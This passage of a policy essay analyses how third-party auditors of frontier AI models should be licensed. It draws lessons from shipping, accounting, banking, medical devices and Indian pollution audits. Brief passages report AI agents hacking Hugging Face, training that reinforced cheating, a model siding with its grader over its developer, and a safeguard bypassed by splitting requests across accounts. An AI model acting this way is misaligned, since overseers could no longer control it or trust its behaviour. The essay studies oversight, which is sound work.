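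Some shipowners also fake the inspector. Recorded Future's *Cyber-Enabled Maritime Sanctions Evasion* (2026) identifies more than 36 inauthentic websites that Iranian and Russian shadow-fleet ships were probably using. Some impersonated ship registries and national maritime authorities, and others impersonated classification societies, which inspect ships. A port official who checked a certificate on such a site would see it listed as valid.

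A false flag leaves a ship stateless, which is a serious drawback. On the high seas, a warship normally needs another country's consent to board that country's merchant ships, but it may board a stateless ship without consent. Western navies began to use this power more often in late 2025. gCaptain reported that they intercepted nine stateless tankers in just over eight weeks, and that nearly 70 tankers had started to broadcast the Russian flag since May 2025, 40 of them after the boardings began in December.

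RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* explains that Russia had previously benefited from weak or false registries, which let it avoid direct responsibility for the old tankers carrying its oil. With fewer flags to choose from, Russia put the tankers on its own register. They now have a genuine flag state again, but that state needs them to keep sailing.

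## One national licensor, or many states under common rules?

If the federal government licensed every AI auditor, a developer operating in the United States would have no other licensor to turn to, whereas a shipowner can avoid strict inspectors by staying out of their ports. Alternatively, several states could license auditors under common rules, as American states do with accountants and European countries do with certifiers of medical devices.

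Some invented figures help to compare the options. Suppose that any licensor, state or federal, has a 10% chance of being lenient.

- With one national licensor, the chance that developers can get a lenient audit is 10%.
- With five state licensors whose licences every state accepts, one lenient state is enough. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.
- If the five states each insist on their own terms, a developer that sells in all of them escapes a strict audit only if all five are lenient. The chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

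The last figure is far too optimistic, because the same lobbyists and the same political mood would affect all five states. A developer might also have to pay for five audits of one model. But the figures probably rank the three arrangements correctly, with one national licensor safer than five states that must accept each other's licences but less safe than five that can refuse them.

### A licence from the Commerce Department

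Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the federal government rather than the states would license auditors. Section 5(c) would require anyone who wants to act as an IVO to get a licence from the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official whom the commerce secretary would appoint. Some summaries of the bill wrongly call its auditors "state-licensed".

The bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A single licensor would also end licensor shopping for the audits it covers, because Alder and Birch would need the same licence from the same office. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for their assessments.

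But the bill would require a licensed auditor only for the largest developers. A developer that had spent $12 billion on a dangerous model but had only $2 billion in revenue over three years would fall below the $5 billion revenue threshold. It would need only the yearly compliance audit, which an unlicensed firm could do. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them.

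In addition to the rule about verified models that turn out to be too risky, the bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an auditor's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that impaired its work, or if it lost its independence from the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also revoke the licence if new technology makes the auditor's methods obsolete. That could happen often in this field, so even an auditor that had done nothing wrong would have to keep improving its tests.

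The department would receive each report at the same time as the developer, so the developer couldn't press for changes to a harsh report before officials saw it. But section 5 doesn't stop the auditor and the developer from discussing a draft. After receiving the report, the developer has 14 days to tell the auditor what it will fix, and the auditor then has seven days to say whether those fixes are enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the department must receive the auditor's opinion and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report.

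Disasters are too rare to reveal careless auditors. The Under Secretary's power to order repeat assessments would address this problem, but the bill doesn't require a different auditor to do the second assessment. A repeat assessment would be worth little if the Under Secretary let Alder check its own work.

Licensed auditors would also get broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious physical injury, not for financial losses such as savings lost in a cyberattack. Victims would also have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that had met its obligations under the bill and the department's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

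Some immunity is defensible. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Few auditing firms could pay for that, so competent firms might refuse the work without protection. But while a court could try to punish a careless auditor under present state laws, the immunity leaves the department as almost the only body that can.

A single licensor would not stop auditor shopping either, because developers would still choose their IVOs, just as bond issuers choose among SEC-registered rating agencies. The bill would require Congress's auditors to report every year on how many IVOs there are and how independent they are from the industry.

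### What would remain of state law

Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers handle those risks, or incident reporting.

The word "new" makes the effect on Illinois uncertain. It could mean obligations that states create after Congress passes the bill, in which case the Illinois audit requirement would survive. It could also mean any obligation that federal law doesn't already impose. Illinois requires audits of companies that the federal bill would not cover, such as one with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent too little on AI development to meet the federal definition. Developers would presumably argue for the second meaning, and a court would have to decide.

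The voluntary licences of Connecticut and California look safer, because section 9 restricts obligations on *developers*. Connecticut could probably keep licensing auditors, but it could not start requiring developers to hire them to assess catastrophic risks.

States could still set terms for the AI systems that their own agencies buy or use. California might therefore buy only models audited by auditors it had licensed. This might give developers a reason to seek a more lenient state, depending on which other licences California accepted. State attorneys general could also request the federal assessment reports and sue developers that broke the federal audit rules.

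The July version's override of state laws has no end date, so a state that thought the federal licensor had become too lenient would have to persuade Congress to change the law. A June draft would have overridden state laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Anthropic sets stricter conditions for overriding state law. Its June framework advises Congress not to override state law unless the federal rules are at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposes. Even then, Anthropic would have federal law replace state law only for specific functions, such as licensing evaluators, and complying with federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

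The FRONTIER Act seems to fall short of this standard. Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. It would also have evaluators publish their own reviews, whereas the bill leaves publication to the developer, which can redact the report. The two differ less on lawsuits than they appear to, because the bill gives immunity to auditors but not developers.

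### The bill's prospects

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026 and had recorded no further action by 9 September. A week later Brett Guthrie, who chairs one of those committees, said a vote on a bipartisan AI bill might have to wait until next year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and a member will have to reintroduce it.

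Democrats won both chambers in November. Rijo (2026) argues in *Democrats win Congress* that this closes the Republican path to overriding state law for at least two years. That claim may be too strong for this bill, since three of its six sponsors are Democrats. But President Trump can still veto bills, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

More states may start licensing auditors. Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that states may move faster than Congress.

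Some delay in creating a national licensor could be useful. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* argues that states are test beds whose experiments should inform a federal law, and notes that states still disagree about outside evaluation. California's legislators added a compulsory evaluation to an earlier AI safety bill in July 2025 and then removed it, while a pending Michigan bill includes one. If Connecticut's pilot shows that a department can't tell good auditors from bad ones, Congress would benefit from knowing that before it puts one office in charge of the whole country. But state experiments are safe only while no state has to accept another's licence.

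### If the only licensor is lenient

The Commerce Department already licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and members of both parties have criticised how it does so. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times investigation that found the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or assemble servers with them. Some had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. The approvals followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive.

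Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, accused the department and its secretary of "corrupt abuse of power" over Nvidia, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026). This allegation comes from a political opponent. The president also agreed to the sales as a matter of policy, so the approvals may be weak evidence of how careful the licensing staff were. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and the department tightened its rules in November.

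Still, the Under Secretary for AI Security would work for the same secretary. A president who wanted to help AI companies could have the secretary appoint somebody who approved weak auditors and never ordered a repeat assessment. Slow licensing alone might be enough, because the duty to hire a licensed auditor begins up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. It would never begin if the office licensed nobody.

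Secrecy would make such leniency harder to notice. In August the White House agreed on a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports a broader concern that a few dominant firms are increasingly shaping American AI rules in private. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Her bill is better in this respect because the department would have to follow the normal public rulemaking procedure.

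If there were only one national licensor, developers could lobby it to be lenient instead of shopping among states. If they succeeded, section 9 would prevent California from responding by requiring a developer to pay for a stricter audit of catastrophic risks.

### Leaving it to accreditors

Software companies have suggested a third approach, in which a state or federal department would rely on accreditation instead of designing its own test for auditors. An accreditation body checks whether a certifier is competent and impartial, usually against an international standard, and re-examines it regularly. A government can then require auditors to be accredited without judging their methods itself.

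The Business Software Alliance (2026) opposed California's SB 813 in an August letter. It wanted the state to rely on national and international accreditation, and on standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. It complained that the bill doesn't require auditors to have a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable audits or independent validation of their methods.

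These criticisms seem fair, and common standards would reduce the differences between states that make it worthwhile to shop for a lenient one. But the alliance argues that companies' own impact assessments and risk management can provide accountability without the problems of outside audits, and it isn't asking for stricter audits. Its members include Microsoft and OpenAI, although OpenAI supported SB 813.

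Accreditation could also lead Alder to look for the easiest accreditor instead of the easiest state, because several private accreditors in the United States compete for certifiers' business. The EU anticipated this problem in Regulation 765/2008, which allows each member state only one national accreditation body, bars those bodies from competing with one another, and normally requires a certifier to apply to the one in its own country.

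An accreditor would also need a good standard to check against. It could confirm that Alder follows its written procedures and keeps proper records, but not that Alder's test for biological-weapons risk works if nobody has agreed what a good test looks like.

### Accountants

In accounting, dozens of licensors recognise each other's licences without an obvious collapse in standards. Every US state licenses certified public accountants, and all the states use the same national examination with the same pass mark, so a weak candidate gains nothing by taking it in another state.

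Nearly every state also lets accountants licensed in other states practise without a second licence, which the profession calls mobility. An accountant licensed in Ohio can work for a client in Indiana without telling Indiana's board or paying it a fee. But the accountant's main office must be outside Indiana, so someone based in Indianapolis can't get an easier licence elsewhere and use it at home. Accountants who work in Indiana this way also accept the Indiana board's power to discipline them.

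The main-office rule would constrain AI auditors less than it constrains accountants, most of whom have local clients and a reason to stay near them. An AI auditor might have three clients, all national companies, and could move its main office to the state with the easiest licence. Indiana's power to discipline visitors would be more useful to copy, because it applies wherever the visitor comes from.

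Mobility originally depended on states having substantially equivalent requirements. Besides passing the examination, a candidate generally needed a year of experience and 150 credit hours of college, about 30 more than a bachelor's degree takes. Concern about a shortage of accountants led Ohio to pass a law in January 2025 that let candidates replace the extra 30 hours with a second year of experience. More than 20 states had passed such laws by the end of 2025, and those in Ohio and Virginia took effect in January 2026.

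Under the old rule, a state that dropped the 150-hour requirement risked making its new accountants ineligible to practise in other states. In 2025 the two national bodies that write the profession's model law removed this obstacle. Eligibility under the new version depends on the individual accountant's degree, licence and examination result, and no longer on whether the state's requirements as a whole are equivalent.

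One state loosened its terms, others soon followed, and the profession then changed the rule that might have penalised them. This resembles a race to the bottom, but the 150-hour requirement may not have been worth keeping. John Barrios found in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (2022) that it had reduced the number of people entering the profession without improving their quality, judging by their careers. The states also kept the common examination. AI auditing has no such examination yet, so if states loosened their terms, fewer shared requirements would remain.

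States license accountants, but Congress doesn't rely on state boards alone to oversee the audits that matter most to the whole country. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges have had to register with a national body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

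A single federal register has not prevented auditor shopping. BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm, became one of the busiest auditors of listed companies. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of a "massive fraud" involving audits and reviews that affected more than 1,500 company filings. The SEC permanently barred the firm from this work, and hundreds of companies had to find another auditor. They could not have kept BF Borgers by having it get a licence in another state. But the ban came more than three years after the conduct began in January 2021.

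The federal layer is also exposed to politics. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the clause did not belong in a budget bill. In July the board's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman. If Congress had closed the board, state licences would still have been in force. Under the FRONTIER Act, AI auditing for catastrophic risks would have no such second layer.

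### Bank examiners

Common rules are of limited use if officials apply them differently, and banking provides an unusually clean test of whether they do. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the 1990s, the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. Both rate each bank on the same scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), based on factors such as its capital, loan quality and management.

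*Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, used this rotation to compare state and federal ratings of the same banks. Without it, a difference in ratings might only have meant that the two kinds of supervisor examined different banks. Because a schedule determined which supervisor examined a bank and when, ratings that regularly worsened under federal examiners and improved when state examiners returned could be attributed to the examiners.

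Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners partly undid this by raising ratings more often. The banks also reacted, holding more capital relative to their risks and reporting more bad loans when it was the federal examiners' turn.

In states whose examiners were especially lenient compared with the federal ones, banks failed more often and were less likely to repay the money that the government lent them during the financial crisis. This suggests that the stricter ratings were not needlessly harsh, but it is a correlation across states and so is weaker evidence than the comparison within each bank.

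Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the reason. State examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and to some extent they had fewer resources. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

This is a problem for a system of many state licensors, because it suggests that some will be lenient even if none is competing for business. California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, might worry about local jobs when deciding how strictly to treat their auditors. Connecticut might lack the staff for strict oversight. Identical statutes would not remove either difference, and developers could exploit such differences as easily as deliberate ones.

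Banks in the study couldn't choose which supervisor would examine them next, so it doesn't show them shopping. They could, however, get a different supervisor by changing charter. Marcelo Rezende of the Federal Reserve found in *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014) that banks received better ratings after they switched, as one would expect if supervisors compete for banks.

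Some of the worst regulator shopping took place between federal agencies. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the companies it supervised. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12 to 15% of its revenue. In 2008 Countrywide had to sell itself to Bank of America, and Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress abolished the agency in 2010 and generally barred banks from changing charter while under a serious enforcement order. A federal licensing law for AI auditors would therefore need to name one agency, as the FRONTIER Act does, and preferably not make that agency depend on fees from a few auditors.

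### Europe's device certifiers

The EU's system for medical devices is the closest existing match to the imagined Illinois amendment. Private organisations called notified bodies certify riskier devices such as pacemakers. Each country's authorities designate the notified bodies based there, but a manufacturer may hire one from any member state and then sell throughout the EU. For years, a notified body that satisfied the least demanding national authority had the same powers as any other.

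The system's best-known failure involved a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its certifier was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants.

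PIP is poor evidence of licensor shopping, because Germany had no particular reputation for leniency. The common rules were more at fault. The court held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices unless something suggested that a device might not comply, so every country could have applied the rules faithfully and still missed the fraud.

The United States, which has one national regulator, did better in this case. The Food and Drug Administration inspected PIP's factory in 2000, found serious manufacturing faults and kept the company's implants off the American market. Those implants were saline, though, so the agency didn't detect the silicone fraud. It also sent its own inspector, which is a stronger check than licensing a private one.

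In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the certifiers by posing as a Chinese manufacturer with a new artificial hip. The hip didn't exist, and its paperwork described flaws like those of a metal hip that its maker had recalled two years earlier. They approached certifiers in several countries, and one in Slovakia was willing to approve the design. Its certificate would have allowed the hip to be sold throughout the EU.

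The test doesn't show how common weak certifiers were, since the journalists were looking for one. But a manufacturer with a defective hip implant would have searched the same way, and would also have needed only one certifier to approve it.

In response, the EU introduced joint assessments in 2013, in which experts from the European Commission and other member states join a national authority when it assesses its certifiers. These were voluntary at first and became compulsory later that year. The national authority still designates the certifiers, whereas the Commission now recognises ship inspectors itself. But Slovakia's officials can no longer approve a weak certifier without officials from other countries seeing the evidence.

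The number of certifiers fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017. A new regulation then made them all reapply under stricter terms, including surprise visits to factories. Only about 20 had qualified when the regulation took full effect in May 2021, though the number had recovered to about 50 by 2025.

Some of the lost certifiers may have been competent. Small ones merged or gave up because compliance cost too much, and the British ones lost their status when Britain left the EU. The fall in numbers still suggests that national authorities had been approving certifiers that could not withstand scrutiny from other countries, but it doesn't show that devices became safer.

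It also created a shortage. Manufacturers often waited more than a year for a certificate, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices to 2027 or 2028, partly because hospitals might have run out of them. AI auditing would be more vulnerable to a shortage because it will start with only a few firms. If a joint assessment disqualified three of Connecticut's five auditors, the other two might not be able to audit every developer on time, and legislators would face pressure to postpone the audits.

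## Which safeguards would work for AI auditors?

States could borrow several safeguards from ship inspection and device certification. Most of these relied on thousands of inspections of things that change little from month to month. AI auditing will have only a few auditors and clients, and its products will change constantly, so states would have to adapt some of these safeguards and replace others.

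### Passing on open findings

IACS's transfer procedure made it hard for a shipowner to avoid an overdue repair by switching inspectors. The procedure worked only if the old inspector had recorded the repair, and it bound only inspectors under the same scheme.

AI auditors could easily keep a list of open findings with deadlines, but they might not be free to share it. Each developer negotiates its own contracts with evaluators, and these often restrict what evaluators can disclose, according to Brundage and colleagues. A statute would have to override any contract that stopped Birch from giving its list to Alder.

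California could also reject Alder's report unless Alder certified that it had received Birch's list. This would work even if Alder held only a Connecticut licence, because the developer needs California to accept the report.

A ship keeps its identification number for life, but AI developers replace their models. Suppose an auditor, Birch, finds in March that users can get around a safeguard against biological misuse by splitting a request between several accounts. In May the developer releases a new model with the same safeguard and hires another auditor, Alder. If the finding is recorded only against the old model, it lapses when the developer retires that model. The statute should keep the finding open until an auditor has tested the new model and found the problem gone.

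A developer could still drop its auditor before the auditor put any findings in writing. US securities law deals with part of this problem for financial audits. A listed company that changes its auditor must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements with the old auditor, who must state in a letter whether it agrees with the company's account. An AI statute could copy these rules and also require the departing auditor to list any tests it had started but not finished.

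### Re-examination by the state of use

Port inspectors could check a ship without its flag state's permission and detain it if it was unsafe, but they had no power over ships that didn't call at their ports.

Developers can't avoid inspection by choosing a lenient state while they sell to Californians. They serve most frontier models remotely, so a California official can open an ordinary account and test the product that Californians use, without the developer knowing that the customer is an inspector. Terms of service sometimes forbid probing that a good test requires, so the statute should let officials and their contractors do it anyway.

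An inspector with an ordinary user account can't examine models that the developer uses only internally, or assess how well it protects its models from theft. Both require confidential access, but the developer doesn't want to hand over its model, and the inspector doesn't want to reveal test questions that the developer could train its next model to answer.

A pilot in the summer of 2026 showed a partial way around this. AVERI (the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage launched in January, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents are hidden even from whoever runs the machine. Both sides approved the software before the encrypted questions and the model were loaded. Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never saw the model's internal values. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight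 and Governance* reports that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing cost, and that legal agreements and code review cost more.

The pilot still required some trust in Google because AVERI could not inspect all of the code, and Google's own services signed the report confirming what the enclave was running. The pilot also used a model small enough to fit on one chip. The method only tests how a model answers questions, so it wouldn't help an official find out why managers had approved a risky release.

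Models also change between audits. If California tests a model in October and gets a worse result than Alder got in June, the developer can reply that it has updated the model since, and this may well be true. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour, compared two versions of a model from a single OpenAI training run. According to MINT Research, in one scenario the later version sided with whatever was grading it over its developer's preferences 87% of the time, and the earlier version 40%.

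The statute should require developers to keep a copy of each version an auditor examines and to report significant changes. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

An auditor who works inside the company could follow these changes as they happen. A new California bill, the Assure Act, would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Whether the bill would encourage licensor shopping depends on who licenses those auditors and whether California accepts licences from other states.

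If a re-examination goes badly, California should be able to refuse the audit without banning the model. Officials might hesitate for months before cutting off a service that millions of people use. Refusing the audit is a smaller step, and the developer would then have to pay for another one to comply with the law. Few states could afford the staff for re-examinations, but several could share one team and one database, as European port inspectors do.

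### Performance records

The Paris MoU's published ratings gave flag states a reason to improve, but its formula would not work for AI auditors.

Suppose Alder has three clients and reports on each of them twice a year. In three years it produces 18 reports, and the formula needs at least 30 inspections. Ignoring the minimum doesn't help. Count a report as a failure if a re-examination finds it seriously wrong, and keep the Paris limit of 7%:

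- Alder's expected number of failures is 18 × 0.07 = 1.26.
- The allowance for chance is 1.645 × √(18 × 0.07 × 0.93) = 1.78.
- The upper limit is 1.26 + 0.5 + 1.78 = 3.54.
- The lower limit is 1.26 − 0.5 − 1.78 = −1.02.

Four failures would put Alder on the black list, but even with no failures, it could not reach the white list. An auditor with a perfect record would need 50 reports to qualify, which would take Alder more than eight years.

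The black list would not work much better. An auditor that got 20% of its reports seriously wrong, almost three times the permitted rate, would have only an even chance of reaching four failures in 18 reports. This assumes that somebody re-examines all 18. If the state could afford to check only a fifth of them, it would have about four results to judge the auditor by.

A state should therefore publish the details of each audit without a grade. It could list the days the auditor spent, the number of staff it interviewed, the findings it left open, and the results of any re-examination. An insurer with $1 billion at stake could read all 18 of Alder's reports, whereas nobody would read 5,731 inspection reports on Panamanian ships.

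### Getting more evidence from each audit

An auditor produces few reports, but each contains many measurements. A licensor can have a second team repeat some of them on the same version of the model. Suppose an auditor, Alder, reports that a model completed 12% of a set of hacking tasks, and the second team gets 22%. If careful testers' results usually have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, Alder's figure is 2.5 standard deviations lower than the second team's. Repeating 20 measurements from each of 18 reports would give 360 comparisons.

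These 360 pieces of evidence would not be independent. If Alder always gave models too little time to finish, all its figures would be too low. But the licensor needs to find exactly this kind of consistent error in the client's favour.

The second team also needs its own tools. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) argues that auditors and the companies they audit increasingly rely on the same models and software, which tend to fail together. It therefore argues that auditors should be graded on their independence instead of simply declaring it. If Alder and the second team both used the developer's own model to mark the answers, their agreement would be weak evidence that either was right.

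Repeating a test can catch careless auditors, but it can't show that the test measures the right thing, even when auditors honestly agree on the result. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it remains "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.

**Planted faults** would give faster evidence of how careful an auditor is. The licensor could hide a known fault, such as a safeguard that fails in one language or a missing entry in a test log, and see whether the auditor reports it. If careful auditors find 90% of such faults and careless ones find half, a test with 20 planted faults and a pass mark of 15 would fail about 1% of careful auditors and pass about 2% of careless ones. Eighteen ordinary reports would distinguish the two groups much less reliably.

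A licensor could test auditors by planting faults in a model and checking whether they find them. If every auditor examines the same test model, the licensor learns which auditors are competent, but a competent auditor may still be lenient with a client. Planting faults in models undergoing real audits would test for leniency too, but some of the developer's staff would have to know about the faults, and a developer that liked its lenient auditor could tip it off. A statute should make tipping off an offence, let the licensor limit who knows, and require the developer to remove every planted fault afterwards.

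**Incident reviews** would assess whether the auditor should have foreseen what went wrong. Port officials already make a similar judgement when they decide whether to blame a ship's inspector for a detention. Reviews should cover near misses as well as disasters, because near misses happen more often.

Reviewers must be able to pursue any relevant evidence, so a statute should let the licensor decide what a review covers. A developer has a reason to exclude whatever would embarrass it most. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three investigators working with METR spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen during training. OpenAI itself reported that training had reinforced complex cheating.

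### An association of auditors

Expulsion from IACS hurt the Polish Register because charterers and insurers insisted on inspectors who belonged to the association. An association of AI auditors would have an advantage over a state licence because an expelled auditor couldn't regain its standing by applying in another state. But this works only if customers care about membership.

AI auditing has the beginnings of such a body in the AI Evaluator Forum, which was founded in December 2025 with eight members, including METR, RAND and AVERI, and aims to coordinate their standards. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people on frontier safety evaluation, perhaps 21 to 50 of them at METR.

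The field is so small that members would be judging friends or direct competitors. If eight auditors voted to expel a ninth, they might well split its clients. IACS had the same conflict of interest when it expelled the Polish Register and spared RINA.

Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. This seems better than a vote among rivals. If a state relied on an association instead, its statute should require published entry criteria, outside inspection of members, written reasons for any refusal and an independent appeal. Membership should never be the only way to show competence, or established firms could use it to keep new ones out.

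### Recognition with conditions

American states accept each other's accountants partly because they all use the same examination. EU countries accept each other's medical device certifiers, and since 2013 experts from other countries have helped assess them. In both systems, states have some information about the accountants or certifiers they accept.

Comparing statutes is not enough to decide which states' licences to recognise, because regulators can apply the same standard differently, as bank examiners did when they used one rating scale with quite different severity. Laws usually recognise licences from states whose terms are equivalent or stricter, as Illinois does for federal rules. California should recognise Connecticut's licences only if Connecticut meets that test, publishes how many applicants it has rejected and how many audits it has re-examined, and lets California's officials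 take part in its assessments of auditors.

A more effective condition would separate the auditor's licence from the terms of the audit. California could accept Connecticut's judgement that Alder is competent but still require Alder to interview staff and read the full test records in any audit it does for California. Most of the $21 million saving in the earlier example would then disappear.

Alder might still prefer Connecticut's licence because Connecticut punished bad work less often. California can address this by requiring out-of-state auditors to accept its power to discipline them, as states do with out-of-state accountants.

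Recognition should not extend automatically to new licensors either. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Virginia's legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027, and the state could be "fertile ground" for start-up auditors. That may increase the supply of auditors, but the newest and fastest-growing ship registries were the most likely to have bad safety records. If Connecticut recognised Virginia's licences, that should not allow a Virginia-licensed auditor to work in California.

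An auditor's suspension in one state also needs to count in others. SB 813 requires California's agency to write suspension procedures that consider six problems, including conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity, but not suspension by another state. The agency could add that, and should do so before it recognises other states' licences.

### Liability

RINA's conviction after the *Erika* disaster showed that a court can hold a ship inspector responsible for poor work. But liability changes inspectors' behaviour only if they expect to be caught and to be able to pay, and AI auditors may expect neither.

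Suppose a careful audit costs the auditor $4 million and a careless one costs $1 million. In the earlier example, carelessness caused one extra disaster per 1,000 audits. An auditor with $20 million in assets and insurance can lose at most $20 million in a lawsuit, so the expected cost of carelessness is $20 million ÷ 1,000, or $20,000 an audit. Even if the auditor had $1 billion of insurance, and the insurer could recognise careless work and charge for it, that cost would rise only to $1 million, which is less than the $3 million saved by being careless.

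Liability would still compensate some victims, discourage outright fraud and give insurers a reason to look at how auditors work. A statute could require auditors to carry insurance and make them liable for gross negligence up to the insured amount, with no limit for deliberate deception. This cap would probably keep competent firms in the market without the broad immunity that the federal bill offers.

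Planted faults could make carelessness expensive much sooner. Suppose each audit contains five planted faults and the auditor forfeits $2 million of its fee for each one it misses. A careful auditor misses 0.5 on average and loses $1 million, while a careless one misses 2.5 and loses $5 million. Carelessness then costs an extra $4 million, more than the $3 million it saves. The fee would have to be high enough to cover the careful auditor's expected loss. This is close to the vigilant scheme in Bova and colleagues' model.

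### The Gujarat experiment

The safeguards above let developers choose their auditors. The best evidence on removing that choice comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

In 1996, Gujarat began requiring highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. Yet plants paid an average of only 24,000 rupees for an audit, even though a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

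Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to the new rules.

| | Existing system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
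| Who checked the work? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeated 20% of readings without warning |
| Did accuracy affect pay? | No | In the second year, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate |

India's existing system of pollution audits produced largely fictional results. Auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, and 29% of their readings falsely showed a plant complying. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, but standard audits cited only 7% for doing so.

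Under the new system, auditors in Gujarat were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one. A stricter licensing test would therefore have done little to improve the audits, because the auditors already knew how to do the job and did it properly when their pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant.

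The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, the plants the regulator was likely to shut down. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

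Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't tell how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. If nobody checked, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. And if the fee were too low, an auditor would skip measurements no matter who had picked it. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect.

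Duflo and colleagues also discuss a theory by the economist Rahman, who proposed that an inspector's employer should secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. They thought surprise checks were a good substitute in Gujarat because pollution varies on its own. Serious faults in AI models are probably much rarer, so a surprise check will usually find nothing even if the auditor was careless. Planted faults would therefore be more useful.

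The project also raised government inspections at some plants from two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports this as a preliminary result and suggests that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. If California re-examined audits but took years to refuse one, it could likewise find more problems without significantly changing what developers do.

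Gujarat made the change permanent. Guidelines issued in 2015 require random assignment of auditors and checks on their work, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

### Random assignment for AI auditors

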